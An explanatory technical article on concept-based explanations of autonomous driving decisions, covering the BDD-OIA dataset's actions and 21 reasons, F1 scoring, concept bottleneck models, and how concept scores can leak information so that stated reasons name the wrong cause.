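# Explaining Driving Decisions through Annotated Concepts, and How Such Explanations Can Name the Wrong Cause

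## Which driving decisions are explained, and with what labels?

A concept-based explanation of a driving decision is a short list of named conditions, such as "traffic light is red", that a model outputs with the decision as its reasons. People choose the possible conditions in advance. Each one is a concept, meaning a variable whose meaning a person can check against the road. A model learns to produce these lists from street scenes in which annotators have marked both what a car could do and why. Much of the research relies on one dataset of such scenes, BDD Object Induced Actions (BDD-OIA). *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced both the dataset and the task.

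People want explanations for driving decisions because many driving models are end-to-end. A single neural network turns a camera image directly into an action such as "slow down", with no intermediate step that a person can read. A pipelined system first detects vehicles, lanes and people, then plans from those detections. Engineers can trace its failures to one module, but they also spend effort on detecting things that never affect the drive. Xu and colleagues wanted something between the two. They observed that drivers ignore most of what is in view, including parked cars and people on the pavement, and attend to the few objects whose change of state would call for a change of action. They named these action-inducing objects. They argued that a short list of explanations is enough because any action has only a handful of possible inducers, and that researchers can add unusual cases, such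 as a broken tree limb in the road, as they turn up.

A car approaches an intersection where the light is red, two people are walking over the crossing, a third is waiting for a bus, and parked cars line the kerb. The car should stop. A concept-based explanation of the stop has two entries, "traffic light is red" and "obstacle: person". It does not include the parked cars.

A heat map of the same decision is a coloured layer over the image, brightest where the pixels most influenced the model's output. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, make their heat maps with Grad-CAM, which locates influential regions from the gradients of the network's output. The map has no labels, so if it is bright over the crossing, the viewer has to infer whether the people, the painted stripes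 or the stop line mattered.

Some datasets explain driving decisions in free text rather than with a fixed list of reasons. A widely used one is BDD-X, for which human annotators wrote explanations of dashboard-camera videos about 40 seconds long. *X-Blocks* (2026) describes each explanation as having an action part and a justification part. One annotator may write that the car stops for the light and another that it lets people cross, and a program cannot easily tell whether two differently worded sentences give the same reason. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) criticizes BDD-X for this, arguing that an interpretable model needs categories that tie an action to a repeatable explanation. With a fixed list of 21 reasons, explaining an image becomes an ordinary classification task with 21 yes-or-no labels. However, the model cannot name a reason outside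 the list or indicate which of two pedestrians a reason refers to.

### How the dataset came about

*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses clips from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. Most driving consists of going straight with little to decide, so Xu and colleagues kept only crowded scenes with at least five pedestrians or bicycle riders and more than five vehicles, in varied weather and at different times of day. The project's web page has "or" instead of "and" between the two counts, but the paper's version is more likely correct. An average BDD100K image already contains 9.7 vehicles, so a filter with "or" would admit many scenes for their vehicles alone, yet the resulting dataset, BDD-OIA, averages 8.0 pedestrians per image, compared with 1.2 in BDD100K.

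The filter left 22,924 clips of five seconds each. Workers on MTurk (Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks) then labelled them for 4 actions and 21 reasons. This is multi-label annotation, meaning that one scene may carry several actions and several reasons at once. Formally, the labels of a scene are a pair of vectors of zeros and ones,

$$(A, E) \in \{0,1\}^4 \times \{0,1\}^{21},$$

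where $A$ has one place for each action, in the order forward, stop, left, right, and $E$ has one place for each reason. If a car could either stop or move into the lane on its left, then $A = (0,1,1,0)$. Nothing in the pair connects a particular reason to a particular action. That a red light goes with stopping is something one infers from the wording.

Xu and colleagues trained and tested on only the last frame of each clip, with 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation (tuning a model during development) and 4,572 for testing. A still frame cannot show whether a man at the kerb is stepping off it or back onto it, so a worker who labelled a clip may have relied on movement that is missing from the model's input. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 15 frames from the original video instead of one. Copies of the dataset also differ slightly.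 Hosseini Azad and colleagues count 22,835 images, split into 16,028, 2,259 and 4,548, so scores from different papers do not always come from exactly the same test set.

The actions are moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning left and turning right. Xu and colleagues had planned separate labels for changing lane to either side, but BDD100K has few opportunities to turn, so they merged lane changes with turns to keep the classes from becoming too small. "Turn left" therefore covers both a left turn at a junction and a move into the left-hand lane. They counted 12,491 labels for moving forward, 10,432 for stopping, 5,902 for left and 6,541 for right, or about one and a half actions per clip.

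### The 21 reasons

The table below gives the full list, using the wording in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which has "Traffic light is red" where Xu and colleagues have only "Traffic light". The last two columns show how many scenes are labelled with each reason according to two papers, which give different counts.

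| Action | Reason | Bearing | Xu and colleagues | Hosseini Azad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | Traffic light is green | for | 7,805 | 4,838 |
| | Follow traffic | for | 3,489 | 7,805 |
| | Road is clear | for | 4,838 | 3,489 |
| Stop/slow down | Traffic light is red | for | 5,381 | 5,255 |
| | Traffic sign | for | 1,539 | 455 |
| | Obstacle: car | for | 233 | 5,381 |
| | Obstacle: person | for | 163 | 1,539 |
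| | Obstacle: rider | for | 5,255 | 233 |
| | Obstacle: others | for | 455 | 163 |
| Turn left | No lane on the left | against | 150 | 4,514 |
| | Obstacles on the left lane | against | 666 | 4,503 |
| | Solid line on the left | against | 316 | 3,660 |
| | On the left-turn lane | for | 154 | 666 |
| | Traffic light allows | for | 885 | 316 |
| | Front car turning left | for | 365 | 150 |
| Turn right | No lane on the right | against | 4,503 | 4,022 |
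| | Obstacles on the right lane | against | 4,514 | 6,081 |
| | Solid line on the right | against | 3,660 | 2,161 |
| | On the right-turn lane | for | 6,081 | 885 |
| | Traffic light allows | for | 4,022 | 365 |
| | Front car turning right | for | 2,161 | 154 |

Both columns contain the same 21 numbers. The two papers' own tables also list them in the same order, and only the names beside them differ, so one list of names has evidently been misaligned with the data. The later assignment is far more believable, because in the earlier one riders block the way in 5,255 scenes and cars in only 233, in city traffic with almost twelve vehicles per image. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reprints the earlier counts.

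The counts for pedestrians differ ninefold, 163 scenes against 1,539. The dataset's makers chose only crowded scenes, and people are nearly always in view, but annotators seldom gave them as the reason for a decision. Even the larger count is under 7% of the clips.

Six of the reasons count against an action. A solid line on the left, for example, forbids crossing to that side. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, turn this into a logical rule. The car "can turn" left if it is in the left-turn lane, has a green light for the turn or can follow a car that is turning. It "cannot turn" if there is an obstacle, a solid line or no lane on the left. It turns left when "can turn" is true and "cannot turn" is false. Hosseini Azad and colleagues put the same six reasons under separate headings, "can't change to left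 lane" and "can't change to right lane", because they appear with all four actions. If a scene is labelled "move forward" and "solid line on the left", the labels mean that the car can go forward and that the line rules out the left. They make little sense as "go forward because of the line". Counted this way, 33 pairings of an action with a reason are plausible: 9 for moving forward, 12 for stopping and 6 for each turn.

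A second set of 1,502 images, nu-AR, uses the same 4 actions and 21 reasons and comes from the nuScenes driving data. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, condense the 21 reasons into six concepts and add a rule for stopping: the car may go only if it has either a green light or a clear path, and there is no red light, pedestrian, rider or vehicle ahead. The rule reproduces the stop labels in 97.1% of cases. They define the pedestrian concept as "pedestrian present", while in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) the concept "person" means that a pedestrian is crossing the street. Someone standing on the pavement could count under the first definition but not the second.

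### Possible actions and chosen actions

An action label in BDD-OIA records what a car in that position could do, not what the driver did, so Dong and colleagues describe the labels as feasible manoeuvres. Recording the driver's choice would have taken much less work, since BDD100K includes readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures the vehicle's motion, and a program can derive one action per image from those readings without annotators.

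Xu and colleagues tried this for comparison. Among 11,236 training images, the IMU data yielded 6,773 cases of moving forward, 4,258 of stopping, 111 left turns and 94 right turns. Fewer than 2% of the images showed a turn, so a model can do well on such data by never predicting one. They also objected that IMU labels reflect what the driver intended, not which other actions were possible. A driver who went straight may have been free to turn but not wanted to. This problem would remain even if turns were common. They concluded that such labels encourage vehicles "that do not know when it is possible to turn."

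Driving data still has the same imbalance. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) derives manoeuvres from the vehicle's path. A clip counts as a turn if the car moves sideways by two metres or more, and any other clip counts as a stop if the car moves forward by two metres or less. Turns make up 12.6% of the 15,639 training clips, so the paper uses each turning clip five times. This evens out the classes but cannot recover the scenes where the driver could have turned but didn't, which BDD-OIA's annotators could label.

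"Possible" describes some of the labels better than others. Annotators seem to have marked "stop" where the situation called for stopping. A car can almost always stop, so a label that meant only that stopping was possible would apply to nearly every clip. Instead, the forward and stop labels add up to 22,923, one fewer than the number of clips, which suggests that annotators mostly chose between the two. For turns, "possible" seems to have its usual meaning.

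### How researchers score the reasons

To compare a model's reasons with the annotators', researchers use precision, recall and the F1 score. Take a single reason, "traffic light is red". Let TP be the number of scenes in which both the model and the annotators marked it, FP the number in which only the model did, and FN the number in which only the annotators did. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

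$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

If the annotators marked a red light in 50 scenes and the model marked one in 40, 30 of them correctly, then precision is 30/40 = 0.75, recall is 30/50 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. Scenes that neither marked do not affect these scores. Counting them would inflate the result, because an average BDD-OIA clip has about 2.5 of the 21 reasons, so a model that never named a reason would still answer 88% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

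Each of the 21 reasons has its own F1 score, and papers on BDD-OIA summarize these scores in two ways. The overall score, $F1_{all}$, is the average result of comparing the predicted reasons with the annotated reasons scene by scene. The mean score, $mF1$, is the average of the 21 separate F1 scores, with every reason given equal weight, however rare it is.

Overall F1 and the mean F1 over classes can differ widely. Suppose 100 scenes have one reason each, a red light in 95 of them and a rider in the way in 5. A model that always answers "red light" is right in 95 scenes, so its overall F1 is 0.95. For the red light, it has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.97. For the rider, its F1 is 0. The mean over the two classes is 0.49, which better reflects the model's failure to identify the rider.

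Published results show the same gap. Hosseini Azad and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.551 for reasons and a mean of 0.384. Behind the mean are an F1 of 0.795 for red lights, 0.114 for riders, and zero for three of the rarest reasons. Among the actions, the comparison with IMU labels even reverses depending on the average. The network that Xu and colleagues trained on the driver's single action has the higher overall F1, 0.715 against 0.665 for the network with multiple actions, yet it scores lower on each of the four actions, and its mean is 0.455 against 0.648. (Each network also faced its own kind of test labels, so the comparison is a loose one.)

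Papers may also calculate scores with the same name differently. Dong and colleagues report that a baseline model has an overall F1 of 0.047 for reasons but a mean F1 of 0.482 across the 21 reasons. A model that gets almost no reasons right should not have a mean that high. They may have included a score for correctly leaving reasons out in the average. If so, their means are not comparable with those in other papers.

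### Three questions that begin with "why"

A high score on either average means that a model gives the reasons the annotators gave. It is less obvious what those reasons explain, because "why did the car stop?" can be read in three ways.

Explaining a stop can mean explaining why stopping was right, why a human driver stopped, or why a model produced the output "stop". Stopping was right at the intersection described above because the light was red and people were crossing, either of which would have been enough under the rules of the road. Why a human driver stopped depends on what she noticed and wanted. She may have seen only the light, or she may have been pulling over to let a passenger out. Why a model produced the output "stop" depends on which changes to the image would have changed that output. Changing the light or the people might not have, because a model can learn to stop for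 the brake lights of a car ahead, which are common at red lights.

BDD-OIA's reason labels record what made an action right or ruled it out. The crowd workers who chose them were not the drivers, and they often labelled actions that no driver took. The sentences in BDD-X come closer to the driver's reasons because they are about an action that somebody performed, although their writers also had to guess at motives from a video. Neither collection contains evidence about any model, because the annotators never saw one at work. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) collects many models that are about equally good on the same driving scenes and compares the explanations of their actions. Where the models' actions have different causes, one label per scene cannot be the true explanation for all of them.

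Xu and colleagues move rather quickly from what justifies an action to what produces it. They write that training a network on "slow down" together with "the traffic light is red" exposes it to the causality between the two. This training teaches the network to output both in the same scenes. Whether the light affects the decision depends on how the network computes the two outputs and whether one feeds into the other.

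## How does a model produce an action and its reasons?

A driving model can compute its action and its reasons side by side from the same image, or it can be a concept bottleneck model, which computes the reasons first and then the action from them. Both kinds can learn from BDD-OIA's labels and give the same sort of output, for example "stop" and "traffic light is red". The reasons have no effect on the action in a side-by-side model, whereas in a concept bottleneck model the action should depend only on the reasons.

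### Side-by-side prediction

The network that Xu and colleagues published with the dataset in 2020 begins with Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. They froze a detector already trained on BDD100K's annotated images, so training on BDD-OIA changed only the layers after it. The detector turns the image into 2,048 feature maps, grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern. The computation then splits into two branches.

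The local branch cuts out the features of each region that the detector proposes as a possible object, using a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The global branch compresses the whole image's feature maps to 256 channels on a grid of the same size, giving a rough summary of the scene's layout. The network then attaches this summary to each object's features, making 2,304 channels per object. A man on the pavement and a man on the crossing may look alike when cut out of the image, so the network needs the summary to tell them apart.

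The selector then uses three convolutional layers to score each object, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network keeps the ten objects with the highest probabilities. At the intersection described earlier, a good selector would rank the red light and the two people on the crossing highest. Some of the parked cars would also get through, because the selector always keeps ten objects. Finally, the network pools the features of the selected objects, and three fully connected layers turn them into 25 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the 4 actions and 21 reasons.

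BDD-OIA has no boxes around the objects that its reasons refer to, so the selector gets no direct instruction about which ones matter. It learns only from the errors in the 25 outputs, which the loss function adds up:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda \mathcal{L}_E, \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{j=1}^{4} L[\hat{A}_j, A_j], \qquad \mathcal{L}_E = \sum_{j=1}^{21} L[\hat{E}_j, E_j].$$

Here $\hat{A}_j$ and $\hat{E}_j$ are the network's outputs, $A_j$ and $E_j$ are the annotators' labels, and $L$ is the binary cross-entropy, $L[p,t] = -t\ln p - (1-t)\ln(1-p)$. If the annotators marked "traffic light is red", an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the reasons count compared with errors in the actions, so at $\lambda = 0$ the network learns only the actions.

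Xu and colleagues trained the network with several values of $\lambda$ and obtained these F1 scores:

| λ | Forward | Stop | Left | Right | All actions | All reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.675 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.696 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.562 | 0.627 | 0.709 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.734 | 0.422 |
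| Reasons only | – | – | – | – | – | 0.418 |

Learning the reasons raised the overall action score from 0.675 to 0.734, but learning the actions barely raised the reason score, from 0.418 to 0.422. Averaged over the 21 classes, the reason score was 0.208, so the network did far worse on rare reasons than on common ones.

### Why the reason labels helped

Xu and colleagues give a causal explanation for the gain, which is that a network given the reasons does not have to work out for itself why some scenes call for stopping. They also mention a more ordinary explanation, that extra labels can act as regularization by keeping a network from fitting chance patterns in a small training set. This could explain why the gain was largest for turns, which have the fewest examples.

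After training, the network's action outputs do not use its reason outputs. Deleting all 21 reasons from the last layer would leave the four action numbers exactly the same. The reason labels affected the actions during training, by shaping the features that both outputs share, and other labels might have had the same effect. If annotators had marked "brake lights ahead" or "zebra crossing in view", the features might also have become better at predicting stops, although neither condition is why a car should stop at a red light. The ordinary explanation, that training on extra labels improves the shared features, is therefore enough. To show that the reason labels help because they name causes, an experiment would have to compare them with labels that are equally detailed and equally predictive but name no causes, which the $\lambda$ experiment does not do.

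For turns, the reasons also partly repeat the answer. Three of them rule out going left, so a network that learns them gets several more labels for whether the left is open. That may be why the score for going left rose by half.

The stated reasons may still be correct, since the red lamp may well cause both the action and the reason. But the F1 scores would look the same if the lamp caused only the reason and brake lights caused the action.

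Another of the 2020 experiments casts some doubt on whether the network's reasons depend on particular objects. With only the summary of the scene and no object features, the network had a reason score of 0.419, almost the same as the full network's 0.422. With ten objects picked at random, it had 0.413. Choosing the right objects therefore added almost nothing to the reason score, even though most reasons are about objects. It helped the actions more, raising their score from 0.704 with the summary alone to 0.734. An output of "obstacle: person" may have come more from the general look of a busy crossing than from a particular person. The summary still contains information about people, however, because it comes from the feature maps of a detector trained to find them.

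Hosseini Azad and colleagues repeated the $\lambda$ experiment in 2026 with a different network, and most of the gain disappeared. Their overall action score was 0.713 without reasons, 0.710 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.715 at $\lambda = 2$. The mean over the four actions rose from 0.698 to 0.709. Their network starts from weights already trained to classify every pixel of a street scene, and their loss counts errors on turns double. Both changes help when examples are scarce, so the reason labels may have had little left to add. This fits the regularization account better than the causal one, because learning which conditions cause which actions would still help a network with good features.

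Their network also has a connection from the action to the reasons, which the 2020 network lacks. It first computes four action probabilities, then feeds them, together with the image features, into the layers that compute the reasons. In symbols, the action is $M_a(x)$ and the reasons are $M_r(x, M_a(x))$. The connection is meant to give these layers the decision they are explaining, so that they can fit the reasons to it. The decision still does not depend on the reasons.

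When the researchers replaced the predicted actions with the annotators' own, the reason score rose to 0.607, compared with 0.563 for the best version that predicted its own actions. A network can therefore predict some of the reasons from the action alone, just as a person told only that a car had stopped in city traffic could guess "red light". The two outputs can still contradict each other. In one test image, the network correctly predicted that a right turn was allowed but gave the reason "no lane on the right". In another, it correctly detected an obstacle on the left but predicted a left turn.

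### Computing the action from concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, the same year as BDD-OIA. It has two parts. A concept encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into a score for each of $k$ concepts, and a label predictor $f$ turns those scores into the output:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

For BDD-OIA, $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ contains the 21 reason scores, and $\hat{y}$ contains the four action scores. The predictor $f$ takes only the reason scores as input, so the image can affect the action only through them. In some models $f$ is a set of traffic rules written in advance, but in the original design it is learned from data, like the rest of the model.

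There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the annotators' true concept labels. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions. Joint training minimizes both kinds of error at once:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c^{(i)}_j\big) \Big].$$

This loss is the same weighted sum as in the side-by-side network, an action error plus $\lambda$ times a reason error. Two models could learn from the same labels with the same loss and reach the same F1 scores, even though the reasons affect the action in only one of them.

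Take the intersection again, with a simplified model that has three concepts. For this image, $g$ outputs 0.9 for "traffic light is red", 0.8 for "obstacle: person" and 0.1 for "road is clear". Suppose that $f$ has learned to compute

$$s = 4\,\hat{c}_{\text{red}} + 3\,\hat{c}_{\text{person}} - 2\,\hat{c}_{\text{clear}} - 2$$

and to convert $s$ into a probability of stopping, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Then $s = 3.6 + 2.4 - 0.2 - 2 = 3.8$, and the probability is 0.98. The light contributed 3.6 to the sum and the people 2.4. If $g$ had missed the people and given them a score of 0.1, then $s$ would be 1.7 and the probability 0.85. The car would still stop, and an engineer could see from the scores that it had stopped for the light alone. She could also overwrite a score by hand and run $f$ again, which researchers call an intervention.

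The calculation explains only the step from concepts to action. The encoder $g$ is an ordinary neural network, and the design doesn't show why it gave the red light a score of 0.9. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cites a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues of which parts of an image concept encoders respond to. The study found that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. For example, a score for "traffic light is red" could come partly from brake lights.

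The design also assumes that the concepts are complete, meaning that once the concepts $C$ are known, the image $X$ adds almost no information about the right action $Y$. In information theory this is written $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. BDD-OIA's reasons probably do not meet this condition, because they leave out, for example, an ambulance coming up from behind and how far away a pedestrian is.

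### Concept bottlenecks for driving

Sawada and Nakamura proposed CBM-AUC in 2022 to deal with incomplete concepts. AUC stands for "additional unsupervised concepts", which are unnamed variables that the model learns from the data and $f$ uses alongside the labelled concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes such models as $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is whatever else the model takes from the input, and counts them among the models with a bypass around the bottleneck. Such a model's list of reasons can be accurate and still leave out the variable that decided the action.

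A bottleneck can also work without human labels for each image. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) used sentences as concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 for traffic scenarios in the form "a photo of ...", added scene descriptions that people had written for the nuScenes dataset, and removed duplicates, which left 643 sentences. They then used CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into vectors so that an image's vector lies close to those of sentences that describe it. A concept's score for an image is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A transformer then takes the 643 scores for each frame of a video and predicts the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead.

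On highway videos from the Comma2k19 dataset, this model's average error for distance was 0.97, presumably in metres, compared with 3.79 when the same transformer used ordinary image features from a ResNet. For steering, the ResNet features were much better, with an error of 0.03 compared with 0.7. Echterhoff and colleagues also showed crowd workers short clips with the three concepts the model had most often ranked highly. For nuScenes, individual workers found at least one of the three correct in 91% of cases and all three in 23%. This tests whether a concept is in the scene, but a concept can describe the scene well without influencing the predicted distance.

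That influence is hard to judge for two reasons. First, the transformer receives the car's recent speed, steering angle and distance to the car ahead along with the concepts. The Comma2k19 frames are a quarter of a second apart, so the last distance is already a good guess at the next one, and the comparison doesn't include a version of the model that uses only this history. Second, some concepts nearly restate the prediction. The model explains short distances with "vehicles in close and medium proximity", which is true but tells a passenger little about why the driver stayed so close.

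*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) builds a bottleneck for video and a dataset to train it, DAAD-X. The dataset has 1,568 clips of 7 to 15 seconds that show seven manoeuvres, from going straight to U-turns. Unlike BDD-OIA, it labels the manoeuvre the driver made. Annotators watched each clip and chose one or more of 17 explanations about the car's situation, such as "road is clear ahead on the left lane". They also chose one of 15 explanations about where the driver was looking, which an eye tracker had recorded. Many explanations are very rare. For example, "Nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" occurs with only 7 clips of going straight, 6 of left turns and 2 of right turns.

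The model takes two videos, one of the road and one of what the driver looked at, and converts both into several hundred or more small pieces called tokens. It groups the tokens into five clusters by how similar they look and how close they are in position and time, so that a traffic light forms one cluster across many frames. It uses the clusters to score each of the 17 explanations about the car's situation, and a linear layer computes the manoeuvre from those scores. The scores form the model's bottleneck, which does not include the gaze explanations.

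The bottleneck slightly reduced the accuracy of one video network, I3D, which predicted 74.8% of manoeuvres correctly without it and 73.2% with the full design. The accuracy of MViTv2, a transformer, rose from 64.0% to 69.7%. Its explanations also scored higher than I3D's, with an F1 of 0.44 compared with 0.39. Averaged over the 17 classes, MViTv2's explanation score was 0.29. The test set had fewer than 160 clips, a tenth of the total, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

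### Scores on BDD-OIA since 2020

Hosseini Azad and colleagues collected the published BDD-OIA scores of earlier models to compare with their own. The table below shows most of them. NLE-DM (2023) uses semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road or car. ABIM (2023) models the relations between objects. A 2024 model uses predictions of where human drivers would look.

| Model | Actions, overall F1 | Actions, mean F1 | Reasons, overall F1 | Reasons, mean F1 |
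|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side network with object selector (2020) | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.422 | 0.208 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.661 | 0.610 | 0.412 | 0.292 |
| CBM-AUC (2022) | 0.704 | 0.658 | 0.522 | 0.342 |
| NLE-DM (2023) | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| ABIM (2023) | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.537 | 0.335 |
| Driver-attention model (2024) | 0.695 | 0.593 | 0.538 | 0.267 |
| Network that feeds actions into reasons (2026), λ = 1 | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.551 | 0.384 |
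| The same network, λ = 2 | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.563 | 0.387 |

The models use different image networks and slightly different copies of the dataset, so small differences in their scores mean little. ABIM's action scores also match the 2020 network's to three decimals, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Over six years the reason scores rose from 0.422 to 0.563, while the action scores did not improve. If these networks derived their actions from their stated reasons, better reasons should have led to better actions. The action labels may be too noisy for any model to score much higher, but the simpler explanation is that most of these networks compute the two outputs largely separately.

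The plain concept bottleneck has a lower action score than the side-by-side network (0.661 compared with 0.734), as expected if the 21 reasons leave out things that matter for driving. CBM-AUC adds unnamed variables and closes more than half of that gap. Its reason scores are also higher, perhaps because the named concepts no longer have to encode information that the list doesn't name.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues also propose a joint F1 score, which counts a pair as correct only if both the action and a corresponding reason match the annotators' labels. Their model scores 0.487 and NLE-DM 0.462. They interpret their model's score as making the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases. But an F1 score is not a percentage of cases, and a model can match both labels without having used the reason to reach the decision.

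### Leakage

A concept score is a number that can carry more information than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model has only one concept, "pedestrian in view", and drives only through crowded streets where a pedestrian is always in view. The light is red in half the scenes, and the car should stop exactly when it is red, but the model has no concept for the light.

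If $g$ did only its job, it would give every scene the same high score, say 0.9, and $f$ could do no better than guess. But $g$ receives the whole image, including the light. During joint training it can learn to output 0.9 when the light is red and 0.6 when it is green. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as "pedestrian in view", and both are correct. Meanwhile $f$ can learn to stop whenever the score is above 0.75:

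| Scene | Pedestrian score | Stated concept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, green light | 0.6 | pedestrian in view | go |
| Pedestrian, red light | 0.9 | pedestrian in view | stop |

The model always chooses the right action, and its concept accuracy is 100%. When it stops, it outputs the reason "pedestrian in view", and there is a pedestrian in the scene. But this explanation is not faithful, because it does not name what the output depended on, which was the traffic light.

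This lowers the loss. With a score of 0.9 in every scene, the concept error is 0.11 per scene, and the action error is 0.69, the same as giving each action a probability of 0.5. With scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the average concept error rises to 0.31. If $f$ is a steep curve that gives stopping a probability of 0.05 at a score of 0.6 and 0.95 at 0.9, the action error falls to 0.05. At $\lambda = 1$ the total drops from 0.80 to 0.36. With $\lambda$ above about 3, these two scores would give a higher total than a constant 0.9, but $g$ could then use 0.990 and 0.999 instead, which produce almost no concept error and still let $f$ separate the two kinds of scene.

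Espinosa Zarlenga formally defines two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's score contains more information about the correct output than the true concept does, $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. In the example, the true concept is the same in every scene, so it contains 0 bits about whether to stop, while the score contains 1 bit. In inter-concept leakage, a concept's score contains more information about another concept than the true label does, $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. The example would show this second kind if the traffic light were also on the list.

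The DAAD-X experiments show that a concept layer can predict manoeuvres well even when its units are not trained to represent the concepts they are named after. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* varies $\lambda$ in the joint loss. At $\lambda = 0$, the 17 units in the bottleneck get no training on explanations, yet the model still predicts 72.1% of manoeuvres correctly. Accuracy is highest, at 74.3%, when $\lambda = 0.1$, although the F1 for explanations is only 0.17. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting used for the main results, the explanation F1 rises to 0.39 and manoeuvre accuracy is 73.2%. Manoeuvre accuracy is therefore no evidence that the units represent their named concepts, though these results do not prove that the final model's scores leak.

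*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the problem to the training objective, which penalizes a concept's variable for containing too little information about the concept but not for containing extra information. In the extreme case, the variable could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. According to the paper, the concept no longer fully explains a variable that contains extra information, and anyone who overwrites the variable to correct the concept may change that information too.

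Leakage was measured by withholding some facts about the images from the concept list and testing how well another network could recover them from the concept layer. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the withheld facts included the colours of the floor and walls. An ordinary network's internal variables removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld facts, beyond what the concepts themselves revealed, compared with 18.1% for a concept bottleneck model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the bottleneck made hardly any difference (18.5% compared with 19.8%).

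A result from 2026 suggests that a bottleneck can even let everything through. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study models that add a concept layer to a finished, frozen network. They point out that such models can reach competitive accuracy with concepts that are random combinations of the network's internal values and mean nothing. Their proof for a simple case runs as follows. A network's internal vector $a$ has $d$ entries but varies in only $m$ independent directions, so $a = Uz$, where $U$ holds those directions and $z$ has $m$ entries. A random matrix $P$ turns $a$ into $K$ "concept" scores, $c = Pa = PUz$. If $K$ is at least $m$, there are enough equations to solve for $z$, and

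$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse. A predictor that learns this calculation gets the original vector back and can then decide exactly as the original network would.

The text-concept driving model is open to the same problem. In Echterhoff and colleagues' comparison, the CLIP image vectors have 512 entries and the model has 643 concepts. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the scaled entries, so unless many of the concept sentences are redundant, the 643 scores are enough to recover the whole vector except its length. In one of their tests, 100 sentences picked at random from the list gave better predictions than all 643, with a distance error of 0.22 compared with 0.97. They suggest that near-duplicate sentences hurt the full version. Whatever the cause, the model did better after losing most of its concepts at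 random, so its predictions do not appear to depend on those particular concepts.

### Is leakage always a fault?

Almudévar and colleagues propose removing leakage by adding a term to the loss. The term pulls each concept's variable towards +3 if the concept is labelled present and −3 if it is labelled absent. In the pedestrian example, the red-light and green-light scenes have the same label, so the term would pull both scores towards the same number. The model also adds random noise to the variables, which makes small remaining differences harder to use. With the strongest version of the term, measured leakage fell from 18.1% to zero on Shapes3D, but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

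The method lowers accuracy. On Shapes3D, the strongest version named the correct shape in 30.1% of images, compared with 100% for the ordinary bottleneck model. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this is not a defect, because the concepts in that test do not contain enough information to name the shape, so a model that succeeds must be using something else. Their weakest version supports this argument but also casts doubt on their leakage measure, because it named every shape correctly with a measured leakage of just 2.5%. Presumably the shape itself leaked into the variables, which a test for floor and wall colour would not detect.

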